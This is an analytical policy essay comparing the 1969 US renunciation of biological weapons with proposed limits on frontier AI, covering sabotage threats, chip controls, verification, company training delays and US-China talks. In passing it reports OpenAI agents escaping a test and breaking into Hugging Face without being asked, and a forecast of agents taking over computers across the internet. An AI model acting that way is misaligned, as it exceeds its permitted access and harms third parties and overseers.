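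This weakens their objection to a negotiated pause, because inspectors who could show when to sabotage a project could also check compliance with a treaty. The two approaches still differ in the penalty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states will break treaties unless they fear force, whereas in Gan's game the threat of a renewed race is enough. Threatening sabotage also carries a serious danger, since an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could lead to war.

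A lead would be worth less if rivals destroyed it through sabotage before it became decisive, and a state that pressed on too far would risk an attack. This gives the leader a reason to stop short of superintelligence, but not to give up a modest lead in ordinary models.

The strategy has two other parts. One is to compete, for instance by making AI chips at home. The other is to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists and small hostile states by tracking chips, protecting weights and preventing misuse. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would let technology spread freely if it mainly helps defenders, and restrict it if it mainly helps attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They would restrict AI that could help engineer germs or attack critical infrastructure, which means denying it to others rather than holding back the leading state's own development.

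### Keeping the lead but promising not to use it

Patell and Guest consider restraint in how the United States uses powerful AI, without holding back the technology itself. The United States would not use AI to threaten another state's survival, even if it could. The aim is to lower the risk that a frightened rival attacks first. The United States would benefit from this restraint even if it expected to win the war, because the war would be extremely damaging.

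The promise is hard to make believable. Patell and Guest use a game in which one state is about to gain a decisive advantage, and only that state knows whether it is aggressive. It sends a signal, and its rival then decides whether to attack before the first state gains the advantage.

Suppose a state signals good intentions with a public promise, and breaking it would damage the state's reputation. An aggressive state keeps the promise only if that damage is at least as large as its gain from domination. If it values domination at 100 and the lost reputation at 10, the promise is worthless. Spending money in advance to show good intentions works no better, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from putting off an attack against it and would spend the money too. The state's intentions may also change if new leaders take over or power changes the current ones.

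Penalties that the state could not escape would work better. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Weapons might have built-in limits that prevent a first strike. The United States could also guarantee that its AI systems would refuse to help subjugate another country, but nobody can yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and rivals would have to trust that the United States had no secret ones. Patell and Guest regard the most binding of these ideas as speculative and politically unlikely.

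They conclude that a rival certain of both American dominance and hostility would be very hard to reassure. Real governments are less certain, so a weaker signal might be enough to stop them from starting a war. More modest steps, such as giving Congress more say over first strikes, might help.

Hendrycks wrote in a later paper that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest reply that this overlooks that states could deliberately build trust. They also note that experts disagree widely about how likely preventive war is, with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high end.

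Adding the risk of attack can change the result of the earlier example. Suppose that pressing on brings a 2 per cent chance of a war in which the leader would lose 100, an expected loss of 2, and that a three-month delay would remove that risk. In the first version, with independent rivals and a six-month lead, the leader would then gain 7 and lose 6 by delaying, so the delay would be worthwhile. In the version where the gain depends on spillover, the leader would gain only 2, so the delay would still not be worthwhile. A credible promise could remove the same risk without giving up any of the lead.

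## Where does the comparison between biological weapons and AI fail?

Nixon lost almost nothing by giving up biological weapons, so he did not need the Soviet Union to do the same. A state that leads in AI would lose too much by giving it up for that to be a realistic choice. It could realistically choose narrower measures, such as a delay or a limit on the largest models, and this difference from biological weapons may matter much less for those.

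### Nothing stands in for AI

In 1969 biological weapons had almost no added value for the United States, which already had nuclear weapons to deter a strategic attack and to destroy cities if deterrence failed. According to *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, Bidgood and Revill's 2026 study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, officials were still disputing the case for biological weapons, particularly because the nuclear stockpile was large and more reliable.

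A state that gave up AI would have no other technology to replace it in writing software, sorting intelligence or searching for new drugs. This counts heavily against renunciation.

The best reply is that a state that pauses keeps the models it already has and gives up only the added value of the next one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's AI.

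But the step from one model to the next can be large. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. The oldest had gone unnoticed for 27 years, according to *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026). A state that had stopped developing AI one model earlier might not have found them.

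Nuclear weapons still substitute for AI in one role, because a state with a secure nuclear arsenal does not need better AI to deter an attack on its homeland. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AI weapons that would leave nuclear deterrence intact, such as a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure, from those that would undo it, such as a way to find every submarine. Nuclear arms can partly deter the use of such a cyberweapon, but they would not deter a rival that could find and destroy them.

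### A weapon with few uses and a technology with many

Bidgood and Revill report that the President's Science Advisory Committee thought biological weapons were slow, unreliable in the field and hard to store, though it granted that they were potent and fairly cheap to make.

Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that states weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness, and that arms control mostly succeeds when the value is low. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical weapons, yet the states that have nuclear weapons keep them, while nearly all governments condemn chemical weapons.

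AI has military value, but its civilian value is much larger. Lamberth and Scharre compare it to electricity and the internal combustion engine. In their view, banning all military AI would be like nineteenth-century states agreeing not to industrialise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. That may be far too optimistic, but nobody expected comparable civilian benefits from biological weapons.

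The weapon's added value, *B* in the inequality that represents Meselson's argument, was almost nothing in 1969 but is very large for AI. This alone does not settle whether a leader in AI should renounce it, because the harm done by each new owner, *L*, could also be larger. A crude germ weapon in a weak state's hands was a local danger, whereas a very capable AI model could do damage in many countries at once. But a leader in AI can't justify renouncing it on the grounds that it has little to lose, as the United States could with biological weapons.

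States have banned particular uses of a technology while keeping the technology itself. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of a treaty that bans lasers designed to blind people but does not restrict other lasers. A similar rule for AI would preserve most of its civilian value. They add that a weapon is easier to ban before armies come to rely on it, and many armed forces already regard AI as "game-changing".

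Differences in timing also weaken the comparison. Bidgood and Revill compared Nixon's decision with two nuclear cases, the Soviet halt to nuclear tests in 1985 and the American cuts to shorter-range nuclear weapons in 1991. They suggest that one-sided steps are more viable once development of a weapon has levelled off. American spending on biological research had been falling for years by 1969, while the compute used to train frontier models is still growing quickly. They acknowledge that three cases cannot establish a rule, but the suggestion is plausible because a government can more easily judge what it is giving up when the technology has stopped changing.

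### The value of being first

The United States gained no lasting benefit from being ahead in biological weapons, and the Soviet Union gained no obvious benefit when it took the lead in the 1970s. Each still faced the other's nuclear weapons.

A lead in AI might last if it let a state improve its AI too fast for others to catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

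How much this matters depends on how likely officials think a decisive advantage is. In the earlier example, the leader lost 6 by delaying three months, and an independent rival gained a 10 per cent chance of overtaking it. Suppose that finishing first might also bring a lasting advantage worth 1,000. If officials put the chance that such an advantage exists at 2 per cent, the delay adds 2 to the leader's expected loss. If they put it at 50 per cent, the delay adds 50, and the gain of 5 from better-prepared defenders is small by comparison.

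The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief, common among American policymakers and think tanks, that whoever first reaches something like human-level AI wins. Trailing developers have matched many frontier abilities within months, which supports this criticism for existing AI but is weaker evidence about AI that does its own research. The winner might also lose control of its AI, in which case finishing first would be worth much less and might do more harm than good.

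In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, Daley (2026) suggests that rivals might accept limited monitoring if neither could be sure that a small lead would last, because each would then value a warning of what the other was doing. A leader that expected a lasting monopoly would have no reason to agree.

### An Army programme and an industry

The Army's biological weapons programme had little support, even within the military. Bidgood and Revill quote a historian who wrote that military men "generally did not feel comfortable with these weapons". The programme was small and had no customers, and Nixon could end it with an order.

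Private companies build frontier AI. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a possible market of $30 trillion. A president would probably need a law from Congress to stop such an industry, and many investors, employees and customers would have reason to oppose one. Companies that wanted to slow down together might also face legal obstacles, and Amodei thinks some forms of coordination would need the government's support.

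This makes restraint harder to carry out, although private ownership also helps in some ways. Companies have reputations to protect, and their employees can object in public, as those who petitioned the government in July 2026 did, whereas staff at Fort Detrick worked in secret. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In October 2026 the heads of six large American technology companies signed a voluntary accord on the dangers of AI, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

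The public may be a stronger force than the companies' goodwill. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. In 1969, by contrast, most of the protest was about gas and herbicides, and biological weapons were a side issue.

Karpf objects to letting companies set the pace themselves. Anthropic was winning the race when it called for a slowdown in September, and a slowdown that keeps the companies in their current order benefits whichever one is ahead. That is a good reason to have someone else design the rules, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

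### Scarce chips

A state that wanted biological weapons in the 1960s needed cultures, growth tanks and skilled people. Ordinary medicine and industry supplied most of the equipment. In 1966, when American officials discussed how to keep the weapons from others, they could restrict information and help, but they had no scarce ingredient to control.

Frontier AI depends on advanced chips, and states can restrict access to them. Hendrycks and colleagues compare these chips with uranium, which let the states that had secured it limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor under US control in whether China closed the gap.

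Scarce chips weaken the case for restraint. Meselson's advice made sense because the United States could not expect to keep an effective germ weapon to itself. If it can keep frontier AI to itself, it can lower its rivals' chances of getting it without giving anything up. Lamberth and Scharre add that chip controls can be useful even when some chips get through, because a rival needs a large number of them to train a leading model.

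Even Dodge and Hochberg, who support denial through strict controls on chips, software, cloud services and the movement of skilled people, admit that the leaks are serious. They report that Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and that at least 11 Chinese organisations had sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. They also cite estimates that the West's hold on the main bottlenecks has a half-life of five to ten years.

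Better methods also weaken the controls. Lamberth and Scharre note that the compute needed to reach a given score on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a task that needs 1,600 chips today would need 100 in three years. Denial also doesn't stop people from running a model that someone has already published or stolen.

Denial can also get in the way of mutual restraint. Amodei's September essay asked companies to slow down and Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry criticised the essay within two days. A government is unlikely to see a proposal as restraint if it comes with measures to keep that government behind. Nixon, by contrast, set no conditions for the Soviet Union when he gave up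 biological weapons.

### Help for defenders

The United States could stop making germ weapons without weakening its defences much. Vaccines, masks and detectors don't require an arsenal, and Nixon kept the research that produced them.

AI models that are good at attacking computers are often good at protecting them too. Dodge and Hochberg write that "the best counter for a sophisticated AI is a better one", and Amodei makes a similar point about carelessly built or misused systems. A state that limited its AI development would therefore limit its own defences, while a rival that pressed on would gain both better weapons and better protection.

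This argument is much stronger for software than for disease. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers in days. Even if AI designed a vaccine in an afternoon, people would still have to test, manufacture and administer it while the disease spread. AI could therefore help attackers more than defenders in biology.

James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, doubts that AI changes the danger so much. He thinks AI makes sophisticated biological weapons easier to design, but that they would still be hard to use and there would still be reasons not to use them. Lewis is right that design was never the only obstacle, as Aum Shinrikyo's failures showed. But unpredictability was one of the main reasons governments lost interest in these weapons, and better design might reduce it.

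If a state delays a model's public release instead of stopping its training, it can still help its own defenders by giving them early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Dodge and Hochberg object that Anthropic created a privileged group of defenders and only delayed the spread of the offensive ability. The delay is still valuable if it lasts long enough for people to install the fixes.

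### Defining a limit and checking it

People broadly agree on what a germ is, so Nixon could renounce biological weapons in a few sentences. Toxins were the main borderline case, and he settled it within three months. AI has no comparable boundary. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a rule of "No AI" would be much less clear than "no gas", because experts disagree about which software counts as AI. An autonomous weapon may also look the same from the outside as an ordinary one. Inspectors could examine its software, but its owner could change the software after they left.

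Dodge and Hochberg object to AI arms control altogether. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a kind of weapon that states can count and cap. In their view, AI is a general-purpose ability, and states compete over the industry behind it: chips, factories, talent and electricity. Arms control's machinery "was never built" for that. The same model could write a legal brief in the morning, a fraudulent email at noon and a protein design in the evening, and an inspector would see no change in any stockpile. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of this part of their article, after one of them had discussed the ideas with it.)

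Lewis agrees that "AI is not a weapon". He contrasts it with missiles, which an existing agreement defines by range and payload. He would amend existing treaties before writing a new one, because nobody yet understands AI well enough to set thresholds that would last.

These objections are convincing against a ban on AI or on all harmful uses of it. They are weaker against limits on the size of models, because training large models takes a lot of physical equipment.

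Epoch speculatively estimated that training GPT-5 took 66 trillion trillion operations. If each chip can do 989 trillion operations a second and achieves 35 per cent of that in practice, a training run of that size would need about 25,000 chips running for 90 days. Somebody who hid 1,000 such chips would need about six years to do the same work.

Several groups have worked out how governments might check such limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would express limits as a number of arithmetic operations and verify them by tracking chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides the problem into finding the chips, showing that known chips are not running a large training job, and confirming that a model's test results are authentic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also covers ways to detect secret backdoors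 in chips and to protect whistleblowers from their own governments.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years of serious effort, partly by installing hardware built for that purpose. The report deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics.

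Daley describes how an agreement between the United States and China might work. Each would require its companies to declare any training run above a set size. Laboratories and data centres would keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A joint office would compare the records with lists of chips and ask for access if they did not match. The agreement would provide warning without imposing a cap, so both states could go on developing AI.

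Amodei suggests that outside evaluators work permanently inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes do at banks. They could see things that chip counts don't show, such as whether a company had ignored its own safety rules. Neither the American nor the Chinese government seems likely to give a rival's evaluators that much access.

Dodge and Hochberg argue that nobody can inspect or cap computing time, model weights or talent. This is in tension with their proposal to deny chips to rivals, including chips already in circulation. That proposal would require the government to know where those chips are. An agreement on limits would also require knowing what the chips compute, but both policies start with locating them.

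Daley is more worried that monitoring undermines itself. Records that prove compliance can also reveal how fast a laboratory works or which sites do military research, so states will limit what they hand over. Opponents at home can use the remaining doubt about cheating to demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of spying. Something like this happened in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

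A limit on training compute would also go out of date. If the compute needed for a given ability kept halving every nine months, then after three years about 1,500 chips could do the work of the 25,000. Newer models can gain ability without a new training run by reasoning for longer when people use them. Daley therefore treats compute as a warning sign, with a limit that negotiators would have to keep revising.

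AI is harder to define than biological weapons but in one respect easier to check. Daley places large computing clusters, in ease of checking, between missile silos, which satellites can see and count, and fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or germs. An inspector can learn very little from a fermenter, and the BWC has never had inspectors. A cluster of 25,000 chips draws a lot of power and needs a correspondingly large building.

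Verification also matters more for AI than it did for biological weapons in 1969. Nixon could renounce them without verifying that the Soviet Union had done the same, because the United States didn't need them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a state that limits itself alone could end up at a strategic disadvantage, so rivals may refuse limits unless they can check on each other.

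Governments have done little to prepare for AI verification. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) judged them less willing to pay for intrusive checks on AI than on nuclear weapons, because AI security was a low priority, though it expected that this might change. Daley notes that scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that were later used in the nuclear test ban's monitoring system, and there will not be that much time for AI. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its talks with China to start preparing verification measures now.

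### The likenesses that survive

Biological weapons can harm the side that releases them, and AI can harm the people who build it. Nixon's public reason for renouncing biological weapons was that their consequences might be uncontrollable, and Lewis describes them as just as likely to infect the attacker as the target. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Amodei stresses that nobody had asked them to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

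Amodei's forecast may be wrong, but the incident shows that AI can cause harm without an enemy or a decision to use it as a weapon. The 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk was a similar accident. The risk of such accidents gives a leading state a reason for restraint whether or not rivals copy its work, so this reason is independent of the argument about falling proliferation costs.

Offensive and defensive research also look alike in both fields. This was a weakness of Nixon's order, which still allowed some offensive research for defensive purposes. AI companies face the same problem when they test whether a model can break into a network, usually by letting it try. A state's promise to use AI only for cyberdefence would be hard to believe for the same reason.

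Rivals may also cheat, or refuse to believe that the leader isn't cheating. The United States destroyed its germ stocks in public and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted facility, according to Bidgood and Revill. The head of a Russian research institute later told Western scholars that the Soviet military would not have believed the Americans whatever they did. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat on any AI agreement because they think the Communist Party would protect Chinese companies, while American courts would hold American companies to the agreement.

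Secret work on AI could do more damage than secret work on germs did, because nuclear deterrence limited what the Soviet Union could gain from its biological arsenal. But secret AI work might be easier to find early than Biopreparat, the Soviet germ programme that posed as vaccine work. A large data centre would be harder to hide, although its owner could claim it was doing ordinary commercial work.

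American policy towards China on AI has been inconsistent. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported on 26 September that the two countries would hold a new dialogue by November. Less than a week later, according to The Star, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety.

### Which differences matter most

One way to rank the differences is to imagine that AI were like biological weapons in one respect but otherwise unchanged, and ask how much the leading state's best choice would change.

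| Rank | Difference | What would change if AI were like biological weapons in this respect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI is very valuable and has no substitute | A state could give up the whole technology at little cost, without waiting for its rivals |
| 2 | Being first may bring a lasting advantage | A few months' delay would cost little, even if rivals copied nothing |
| 3 | AI depends on scarce chips | Denial would mostly fail, and inspectors would lose the easiest thing to count |
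| 4 | AI is hard to define | States could agree on a simple rule, though they would still have to check it |
| 5 | AI helps defenders | Withholding dangerous models would leave defenders no worse off |
| 6 | Private companies build AI | A president could stop the work by order |

A state considering only a short delay would keep its current models and lose little of AI's value, so its decision would depend less on that value than on how likely it thought a lasting advantage was. Nobody has good evidence on that likelihood, but AI's value is already obvious, and it is enough to rule out a renunciation like Nixon's.

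Chips rank above definition because they give the leader an alternative to restraint and also make an agreement on restraint easier to check. The effect on defence ranks no higher because it varies too much between software and biology.

Private ownership comes last because it affects whether a government could carry out a slowdown more than whether a slowdown would be wise. It could still prevent one in practice, because some companies' share prices depend on AI, while none depended on anthrax in 1969.

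## Which limits on AI most resemble the 1969 decision?

A state that leads in AI is unlikely to give up the whole technology, but companies and governments adopted or proposed many smaller limits in 2026. Three tests show how closely each limit resembles Nixon's decision: whether the leader gives something up, whether that changes what others do, and whether the leader publicly declared a limit that will last.

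The 1969 decision does not clearly pass all three tests. The United States gave up a weapon that its own officials thought nearly useless, along with the option of restarting production within 30 days. It announced the decision publicly and, apart from the CIA's secret store, is not known to have broken that commitment in 57 years. The effect on other countries is uncertain, because the decision helped to make the BWC possible but the Soviet Union expanded its programme. An AI measure can therefore resemble the 1969 decision without a proven effect on rivals, but it needs a plausible one.

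The table also marks whether each measure is restraint or denial.

| Measure | Type | What the leader gives up | Effect on others | Declared and lasting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon's decision, 1969 | Restraint | A weapon of little use | Uncertain, but it helped a treaty | Yes |
| Limited release of Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Part restraint, part denial | About two months of general sales | Short delay | Declared, but brief |
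| White House accord, September 2026 | Promise of safety checks | Almost nothing | Covers six US companies | Declared, but voluntary |
| US chip rule, November 2026 | Denial | Some sales | May slow Chinese companies by months | Declared, but a government can reverse it |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Restraint | Six weeks or more on one model | Very small | Declared, but temporary |
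| Proposed wait of 60 to 90 days | Restraint | Two to five months of progress | Would bind US companies only | Would be law |
| Refusing help with biological weapons | Restraint | Very little | Depends on open-weight developers | Could be both |

### A model for selected defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of software flaws, from general release. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. In June Epoch AI judged that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, although the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Anthropic was therefore holding back a product that customers would have paid for.

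But Anthropic kept the model and chose who else could use it. That looks less like Nixon's decision than like American policy in 1966, when officials wanted to share data on chemical and biological weapons only with Britain, Canada, Australia and France.

The restriction was also short. On 9 June, nine weeks after disclosing Mythos Preview, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, which would be less able to help with anything dangerous. Anthropic was now restricting some uses of a model instead of withholding the model entirely.

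Safeguards like these protect people only until somebody offers the same ability without them. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic calling that summer for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations", while also saying that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Anthropic thus wanted others stopped from copying its models' abilities, so that its own restraint would remain effective. Chinese developers argue that openness helps defenders more than attackers. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that they promote open-weight models partly because security teams can inspect, change and run them for defensive work. This does help defenders, but attackers can also inspect, change and run the models.

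### Six weeks that may amount to three days

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

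Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) posted for discussion in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12 to 23 per cent of a 6-to-12-month lead.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay of one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they said their model probably understates the effect a little. The effect is so small because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods and using existing models, so the run that starts in January should be better than the one they would have started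 in November. If the forecasters are right, even a rival that copied everything Anthropic did would lose only a few days.

Anthropic also adopted, as an experiment, a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, and compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

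Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the idea with the AI Futures Project's own model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, where ASI means artificial superintelligence. They and Lifland measure the delay to different milestones.

| Wait before using each new model for AI research | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
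|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The total delay can exceed the wait because the wait applies to each new model. It doesn't grow much further because researchers keep working with the newest model they are allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the latest one. The two sets of results agree well, but this is weak confirmation because they come from the same forecasting model. Lifland stresses the wide uncertainty and calls it generous to assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

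In September Amodei had argued that "even an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year, so on these figures the proposal falls well short of its purpose, though it may still be worth having.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This may affect rivals more than the training delay, because it deprives them of new models to distil even while Anthropic's research continues.

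OpenAI has also paused its own model training, but under pressure. Its agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face in July, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the pause, Axios reported. That is more like closing a laboratory after a leak than giving up the weapons it makes, as the United States did in 1969.

### Leading by example among companies

Amodei explains how one company's restraint could spread through what he calls the Race to the Top. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, the other companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. Amodei's account is more specific than Nixon's hope that "the examples we set today" would contribute to peace, because it explains why other companies would follow.

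The evidence for it is mostly Amodei's own account. He also admits that being ahead strengthens the example but speeds up the whole field. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its competitors into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. That is a bad trade if the safety practices are not good enough.

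The mechanism also works through recruits, customers and newspapers that American companies share. It gives the Chinese government no obvious reason to do anything.

Patell and Guest describe another problem with restraint by companies. Research they cite on Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo found that Chinese military researchers treated private firms' abilities as an extension of American state power. If Chinese officials still think this way, they will count Anthropic's models as American strength, but they have no reason to take Anthropic's six-week delay as a promise from Washington, especially while other American companies continue training.

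### Asking for a law

In a July petition on the website *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 AI company employees ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories did not promise to slow down themselves, explaining that every company and country is under intense pressure not to do so alone. One of them added that pacing would work only internationally, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

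This is closer to the preparation that the United States skipped in 1969, and no part of it resembles a renunciation. In 1969, the United States could accept the risk of ending its biological weapons program without knowing whether any other country had done the same.

Amodei's proposed legislation goes further. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The waiting period would apply to AI research, and an agency could lengthen it. The government could also block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

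Of the general limits now under discussion, this one is closest to the 1969 decision in one important way. The American state would restrict the country's own strongest developers without first requiring China to do the same, and a law would still apply if a company changed its mind. But Amodei also rejects a pause and wants to maintain export controls. Mowshowitz reports that he backs three bills on chips, so the plan combines restraint at home with an effort to deny technology to other countries, which Nixon's decision did not include.

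The AI Futures Project's plan would follow the order of events after 1969 more closely, with a one-sided act before a treaty. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The project thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a domestic slowdown alone cannot be enough. But this plan is the furthest from 1969 in what the country could lose, because Nixon gave up a weapon he did not want, whereas a president who adopted the plan would be risking the country's lead in AI.

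### What Washington says

The administration has preferred to let companies police themselves. In September 2026, both Trump and Congress resisted the companies' warnings, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down.

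It was a fair question to ask any one company, and Anthropic's delay two months later showed that a company can act alone. But it does not address the employees' point about competition. A company that slows down alone bears all the disadvantages, while its rivals keep most of the benefit.

On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangers including hacking and biological and chemical threats. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and an independent board committee should oversee all three layers.

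The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It limits how companies supervise their models, not what they build. The text leaves room for later laws, and Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

When Amodei published the November plan, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The phrase means an industry shaping the rules to protect itself, usually from smaller competitors that can't afford to comply. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also suggests that the companies may want rules that cement their position. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) argues that governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously without letting it entrench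 American laboratories. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that the plan got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

The charge has some merit, because Anthropic would be among the companies best able to pay for audits and resident evaluators. But some details count against it. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite of both. The waiting period would also most affect whichever company has the newest model.

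The politics of restraining AI are almost the reverse of those in 1969. Nixon restrained a government programme over mild objections from the officers who ran it. In 2026, companies have asked the government to restrain them, and it has declined. Apart from the accord, which restrains little, nearly all the American restraint so far has come from companies, whose directors can withdraw it whenever they choose.

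### The chip rule is denial

The federal government has acted more firmly to limit other countries' access to AI. The November chip rule restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad. Chip makers and data centre owners may lose some sales, but the rule does not require American developers to give up any of their own AI.

This measure probably affects rivals more than any other in the table. Moonshot expects much slower releases if it loses these chips, and no company's restraint has led to a comparable forecast. That is a strong argument for denying China the chips if a government only wants to slow it down.

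Meselson hoped renunciation would persuade other governments that germ weapons were not worth having. Restricting access to the best chips cannot work that way. A government that sees the United States guarding them will more likely conclude that AI is worth a great deal, and will have more reason to make its own. Dodge and Hochberg accept this competition and want the United States to go "as quickly as possible" while it restricts everyone else.

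### What Beijing says

Chinese officials now describe the danger in strong terms without proposing to slow down. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster. It warned that such AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, no outlet of such authority had used stronger language about a threat to human existence (reported in jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). The essay does not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy.

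Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that the government's own AI safety framework includes a similar warning that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. Chinese companies, meanwhile, discuss self-improving AI as a goal. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies expect AI to match people but think less about AI that far surpasses people, which might explain why the companies worry less.

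The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. On 20 November, a day after meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said that they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails". Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, added that neither leader wants machines to make military decisions without people. China's published account gives few further details. Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not require either side to give up anything, but it would let each learn about accidents that both have reason to fear.

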